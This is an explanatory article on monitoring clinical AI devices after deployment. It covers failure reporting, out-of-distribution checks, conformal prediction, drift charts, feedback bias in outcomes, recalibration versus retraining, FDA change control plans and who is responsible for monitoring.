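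The reports are often uninformative. None gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date. The two reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose meter, but according to the reports, the device was not involved. In another case, an analysis of a patient's heart arteries was negative, but the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not to the software.

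A more basic problem is that some of a model's faults can't be detected one patient at a time. If a device estimates a patient's risk of a disease at 80% and the patient turns out to be healthy, the device has not necessarily malfunctioned, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives 100 patients that estimate and only 30 of them are ill, it is clearly miscalibrated, but no individual case would prove it. Babic and colleagues point out that the reporting system has no place to record faults of this kind, or a change in the patients or in the relation between inputs and disease.

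Someone also has to notice a problem before reporting it. Doctors who find a device unhelpful may stop paying attention to it. A missed cancer may be discovered two years later, when nobody remembers that the software had scored the scan. The decline of Kopanitsa's System A would probably have produced no reports, since it showed only when someone compared many thousands of predictions with the patients' outcomes.

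## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and correcting the model

Outcomes like those that revealed the decline of Kopanitsa's System A can take months to arrive, so makers and hospitals also look for warning signs that don't depend on outcomes. They can check each image or record before the model scores it and monitor all the device's inputs and outputs for changes.

### Checking one input at a time

The simplest checks are written rules, such as rejecting a creatinine level of 88 mg/dL or an image below a minimum size. These rules catch only the faults that someone thought of. To catch others, developers compute a score for how much an input differs from the training data and reject anything above a threshold. Researchers call unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution (OOD). *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that without screening,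 a device may return a probability even for an irrelevant image.

One common OOD score is the probability the model gives its most likely diagnosis. If that probability is low, the input may be unfamiliar. This score takes almost no computation, but it misses inputs on which the model is confidently wrong. For example, at least one of the two creatinine rules was confidently wrong for a patient with a level of 6. Other scores measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Developers can also train a second network to compress and rebuild the training images, then measure how badly it rebuilds a new one.

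Published detection rates are high, but some of the tests are easy. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for an input check tested on 50 brain scans and 50 other images, including photographs and X-rays. The check rejected all 50 other images, but also one brain scan. With so few scans, the true rate of wrong rejections could be from almost zero to about 11%. Even at the measured 2%, a clinic where one image in 1,000 is unsuitable would see about 20 wrong rejections for each correct one. The test also included no brain CT scans or blurred MRI scans, which would be harder to distinguish from suitable scans.

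Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025), in *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, tested a harder task: picking out side views among chest X-rays taken from the front. Their method classified 97.5% of images correctly, and its only errors were side views it missed. For microscope slides of lung cancer, *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* describes a detector that found 91.9% of the foreign slides at a threshold where 90% of the slides it flagged were foreign. The 90% figure depends on the mix of slides, just as PPV depends on prevalence, and would be much lower in a laboratory that rarely receives foreign slides.

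The detector's threshold can also fail at a new hospital. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) tested a program meant to detect computer-generated chest X-rays. The researchers set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of genuine X-rays from the National Institutes of Health. On 957 genuine X-rays from another collection, it wrongly flagged 59.4%. When it used features from a different neural network, it flagged 15.9%. The program was tested on fakes rather than unfamiliar patients or scanners, but any detector whose threshold is set using one hospital's images could have the same problem.

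### Conformal prediction

An input can be familiar and still be hard to classify, so some devices also estimate how uncertain each result is. One way is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which the more elaborate methods did not consistently outperform the confidence of a single network. None of these estimates comes with a guaranteed error rate, but conformal prediction offers a guarantee under one condition.

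Instead of a single diagnosis, the method returns a set of diagnoses that should include the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The developer needs some patients with known diagnoses who were not in the training data. With 99 of these calibration patients, the procedure is as follows:

1. For each patient, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. The result is a score that is high when the model did badly.
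2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.7.
3. For a new patient, keep every diagnosis whose score is at most 0.7, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3.

If the model gives a new patient probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 10% for a normal chest, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The choice of the 90th score follows from a counting argument. The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows it yet. Together with the 99 calibration scores, that makes 100. If the new patient comes from the same population, this score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is within the cut-off if its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. For n calibration patients and an error target of α, the rank is

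(n + 1) × (1 − α) = 100 × 0.9 = 90,

rounded up if it is not a whole number. The argument doesn't require the model to be good. A poor model will just return larger sets.

The 90% guarantee requires new patients to be exchangeable with the calibration patients, meaning that every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. A new scanner can break this condition. If it blurs the images and the model gives lower probabilities to correct diagnoses as a result, perhaps only 70% of new patients will score 0.7 or less. The sets will then include the right diagnosis 70% of the time, not the 90% stated on the device's label.

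A change in prevalence can also break the guarantee, because the 90% is an average. Suppose the sets include the right answer for 94% of healthy patients and 54% of ill ones (invented figures). If 10% of patients are ill, the average is

0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%.

If 40% are ill, it drops to 78%. Mehrtens and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in skin images, where the sets met the overall target but included the right answer too often for ordinary moles and not often enough for melanoma. In a second experiment, on tissue images, the guarantee failed at hospitals that had supplied no training data, and also when the researchers changed the share of tumours. Recalculating the cut-off from 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

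Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, reports a much larger failure. Five models for detecting chronic kidney disease, trained on records from a hospital in India, were tested on 97 patients from Boston. The sets were meant to include the right answer for 90% of patients, but did so for only 21% to 25%. The logistic regression gave every patient a single answer, which was right for 23 of them. That is also the number who had the disease, so the model may have called everyone ill. The test was deliberately severe, because seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records and had to be filled with typical values from the training data, and the disease was much rarer in Boston. The result is poor evidence of how far coverage usually falls, but it shows that the method itself doesn't prevent a drop this large.

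Even when the guarantee holds, it may be of little use for a yes-or-no question. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a device meets a 90% target if it gives both possible answers, "cancer or no cancer", for 90% of patients and a wrong single answer for the other 10%. They also warn against keeping only the single answers and assuming that 90% of those are right, because the guarantee applies to all patients together, not to any particular subset.

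OOD detection and conformal prediction can work together. The lung cancer system screens out foreign slides first, so the remaining ones are more like the calibration slides. If the screening misses foreign slides, the guarantee may not hold. A pathologist still needs to review the rejected slides.

### Watching the whole service

Drift monitoring looks for changes across many patients by comparing recent inputs with a reference set. The comparison uses a distance such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or, for a single measurement such as age, a standard statistical test. The same tests can also compare the device's outputs. In the X-ray experiments by Badea and colleagues, a test on the network's outputs raised an alarm for 52% of the altered conditions, far fewer than the test on its features.

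An alarm does not mean that the model has got worse, so Badea and colleagues also tried to predict, without using any diagnoses, how much each alteration would harm the model's performance. For errors in the predicted probabilities, the best predictor was how far the average probability had moved, and the feature distances did no better than assuming the same average harm for every alteration. But for loss of discrimination, a feature distance ranked best. A hospital that relies on the displayed risks may therefore need a different monitor from one that uses the device only to rank patients.

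Drift tests compare batches, while a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence case by case. Suppose a device normally flags 10% of X-rays, and the hospital wants to know if the odds of a flag have doubled. Odds of 1 to 9 would become 2 to 9, or 18.2%. For each flagged X-ray the chart adds

ln(0.182 / 0.1) = 0.60,

and for each unflagged one it adds

ln(0.818 / 0.9) = −0.10.

The total can't fall below zero. If nothing has changed, it drops by an average of 0.03 per X-ray, so it stays low. If the odds have doubled, it rises by an average of 0.03 per X-ray and reaches an alarm limit of 3 after roughly 100 X-rays.

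Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used charts of this type to track two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images from two NHS trusts in the UK. The charts also accounted for each patient's age and sex. The researchers set each limit so that a stable device would have about a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. Each finding needs a separate chart for each direction of change, which raises the overall chance of a false alarm. With ten findings and two directions, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% if the charts were independent. In the study, most findings remained stable and the charts produced few alarms.

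The service also searched for unusual images, and the outliers it found mostly had fixable quality problems. The number of outliers is less informative, because the researchers set the threshold just above the 90th percentile of the images' own distances. That threshold would flag nearly a tenth of any collection, whatever its quality. These results come from only one of the two trusts, because the system at the other had deleted the raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers extracted them.

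Luis and colleagues also measured how often readers accepted the products' findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement was stable at one trust but rose at the other. The researchers suggest that readers there were becoming too trusting of the software (automation bias). The readers may also have been getting better at using it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations without a reference standard, but a rise in agreement is a reason to check some of the accepted results.

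### When the inputs go stale

Kopanitsa's results suggest that devices that use clinical records also need monitoring for outdated or incomplete inputs. A hospital can count missing and late values every day without waiting for outcomes.

Interpreting such counts requires a record of what the model received at the time, because gaps in the hospital record may have been filled in since. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard log called MedLog. Each time a model runs, the log stores the model's version, inputs and outputs, along with any outcome or feedback that arrives later.

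They used it to examine BEACON, a model that uses lactate and other inputs to warn of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if the last lactate test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors could have mistaken the falling score for a sign of recovery when the patient hadn't been tested recently.

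The developers had tested for this effect before deployment and found only a minor one. But their test excluded times when lactate or blood pressure measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs.

### Late outcomes and altered outcomes

Once patient outcomes are known, a hospital can measure sensitivity, PPV and calibration directly. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose PPV fell over time as false positives increased. This tracking gives the most direct evidence of a decline, but it is slow. By the time an interval cancer appears, the maker may have replaced the version that scored the mammogram.

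Small numbers of cases add to the delay. If a hospital has ten cases of a disease each month and the device's sensitivity drops from 90% to 80%, the device will miss an average of two cases a month instead of one. But even at 90%, it would miss two or more in about one month in four. Splitting the results by group makes the numbers even smaller. In Bern, a CUSUM chart of the gap in AUROC between men and women briefly reached 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225. Noori and colleagues think the spike probably occurred because each 18-day period included few patients.

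A harder problem is that doctors act on the device's outputs, which changes the outcomes used to evaluate it. This may also have affected Kopanitsa's results. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and 50 of them would need intensive care without early treatment. Doctors treat them early and prevent 20 of these admissions. The records then show 30 correct alerts and 70 false ones, so the PPV appears to be 30% instead of 50%, and it would appear even lower if doctors prevented more admissions.

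Retraining on these records would make the problem worse. The new model would learn that such patients have a 30% risk, which is true only if they are treated early. With a threshold of 40%, it would raise no alert. The early treatment might then stop, in which case 50 of every 100 such patients would need intensive care, as before.

For diagnostic devices, the bias can instead make performance look better than it is. If a device flags 60 of 100 patients who have a disease, and doctors test everyone it flags, they diagnose all 60. If only 10 of the 40 missed patients are diagnosed later, the records contain 70 cases. The device found 60 of those, so its sensitivity appears to be 86% when it is actually 60%.

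Alerts may also change a model's inputs. In Bern, 74% of patients had a lactate test within four hours of a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarms. If the alarms did prompt the tests, the model's output affected how recent its next input was.

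One way around these problems is to run the model without showing anyone its scores, as in the Boston study of Epic's sepsis model. This keeps the scores from affecting outcomes, but it also means patients get no benefit, so it is best suited to a trial period before use. Another is to have people check a random sample of cases regardless of the device's result. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for software that reports normal X-rays with no radiologist involved, since there is no longer a radiologist's report to compare with the software's. The sample has to be large, because if one in 200 of the "normal" X-rays is abnormal, checking 200 has a 37% chance of finding no errors, and checking 600 still has a 5% chance.

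### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on the cause. If a laboratory has changed its units, the hospital should repair the data feed rather than the model. Guan and colleagues describe a pneumonia risk model that failed at a new hospital because doctors there admitted different kinds of patients to intensive care. Sometimes the safest response is to switch the device off, as the University of Michigan Hospital did with a sepsis model in April 2020, when changes in its patients during the pandemic caused false alerts.

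Some problems need only a change to the alerts. Doctors in Bern complained that BEACON sounded too often just after patients arrived. In the log, 16.5% of alarms did come in the first hour, at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and those who didn't. The hospital now withholds alarms during that hour, when doctors are at the bedside anyway.

When the model itself no longer fits the patients, there are three main options, and testing on local patients should come before any of them:

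| Step | Data needed | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Local testing | Local inputs and outcomes, with enough ill patients | Stored records may be cleaner than live ones |
| New threshold | Local scores and outcomes | Exchanges missed cases for false alarms if the ranking has worsened |
| Recalibration | Local scores and outcomes across the range of risks | A badly fitted curve can make the displayed risks worse |
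| Retraining | Many labelled cases and a new test set | New errors on patients the old model got right |

Local testing can require thousands of patients, as Kelly and colleagues estimated for breast screening. A smaller test can still reveal a gross failure, such as a device that flags half of all healthy patients.

If a new scanner has raised all scores by a similar amount, a higher threshold can restore the old balance between missed cases and false alarms. The method of Roschewitz and colleagues, which Guan and colleagues include in their review, can do this without outcome data by adjusting the scores from the new equipment until their distribution matches the old one. This assumes that the mix of patients has not changed. During a pneumonia outbreak, forcing the share of flagged X-rays back to its old level would leave many of the additional cases unflagged.

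Recalibrating with an intercept and a slope requires estimating only two numbers, so it can work with fairly few outcomes. Isotonic regression is more flexible and fits a rising series of steps instead of a smooth curve. Eniolade compared both methods on the Indian kidney data by measuring the average gap between predicted risks and actual rates of disease. Isotonic regression reduced the gap for the logistic regression from 0.345 to 0.022, but the two-number method increased it for another model from 0.031 to 0.307. The calibration set had only 60 patients, so chance may have affected both results. Neither method helped in Boston, where the gap for the best version of each model was between 0.68 and 0.76. The outcomes used for recalibration have to come from the hospital that will use the scores.

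**Retraining.** Only retraining can teach a model a new relation between inputs and disease or improve its ranking of patients. It can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses accuracy on rare conditions or groups that are scarce in the new data. Guan and colleagues cite simulations in which repeated updates increased false positives while the AUROC appeared stable. Retraining on the full history of records was more reliable than updating with recent ones alone. But after a change in treatment or in the definition of the disease, older records reflect a relation that no longer holds, so developers have to decide how far back the training data should go.

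Retraining is often unnecessary. In one comparison of five updating strategies for a clinical model, simple recalibration often did as well as more complex methods. In another study that Guan and colleagues review, full retraining was needed only after major shifts.

### Planning changes in advance

In the United States, a maker that significantly changes an authorised device may have to apply to the FDA again. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device, listing certain changes in advance. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later make the listed changes without another application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

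According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a plan can cover automatic or manual updates, either for all users or for a single site.

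The guidance gives the hypothetical example of software that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms without losing more than a fixed amount of sensitivity. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the permitted loss is two percentage points (the guidance leaves the numbers open). If the retrained model has significantly fewer false alarms and a sensitivity of 90.5%, with a confidence interval from 88.6% to 92.4%, the maker can release it, update the labelling and inform users. If the interval started at 87%, the test would not have ruled out a loss of more than two points, and the maker could not release the model under the plan.

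In the same example, the maker discovers that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan covered only detection, so the maker has to apply again. In another of the FDA's examples, the change was on the list, but the maker had to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, which also requires a new application.

Changing the plan itself may require one too, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024). A PCCP is therefore most useful for changes the maker can foresee, such as support for a new X-ray machine. If an unexpected shift requires a change outside the plan, the ordinary rules apply.

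Under the guidance, makers should also explain how they will monitor performance after an update, including in subgroups, and whether they can return devices to the previous version. The guidance is not binding, but makers must follow a plan once it is authorised. Brown and Szewczyk warn that a maker who departs from the plan may be selling an illegally altered or mislabelled device.

### Who does the monitoring

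Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in the United States and Europe between April and June 2024. Ten were not monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still being evaluated. The group's most common monitoring method was comparing the device's results with radiologists' reports by hand. The radiologists complained most often about lack of time, and one had done the work unpaid.

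Some hospitals give radiologists a button to record whether they agree with the device. One interviewee objected that people tend to click when the device is wrong and not when it is right, which can make it seem much less accurate than it is. For example, if a device is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, and radiologists click for 80% of the errors but only 10% of the correct results, 40 of the 135 clicks will report errors. The apparent error rate will be about 30%, although the true rate is 5%.

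Most of the radiologists thought hospitals and vendors should share responsibility. In practice, each may depend on the other. Vendors need patient data that hospitals are reluctant to release, while one radiologist said the vendor had offered "no monitoring suggestions". *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is another interview study of this problem.

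The FDA and the EU's Medical Device Regulation both require device makers to monitor their products after sale, as Chow and colleagues note. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists keeps a voluntary register of where hospitals use AI, but at the time of the study it did not include performance data. The American College of Radiology had just launched one meant to track performance.

The UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026, according to *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026). Harvey expects this to benefit patients and developers only if someone enforces and pays for the monitoring.

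In November 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI announced that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting medical device problems, and has received the first ones.

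Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before buying a device, who has the authority to take it offline. A doctor can ignore a single result, but someone has to be able to suspend the device for a whole department, and someone has to decide when it is safe to switch back on.
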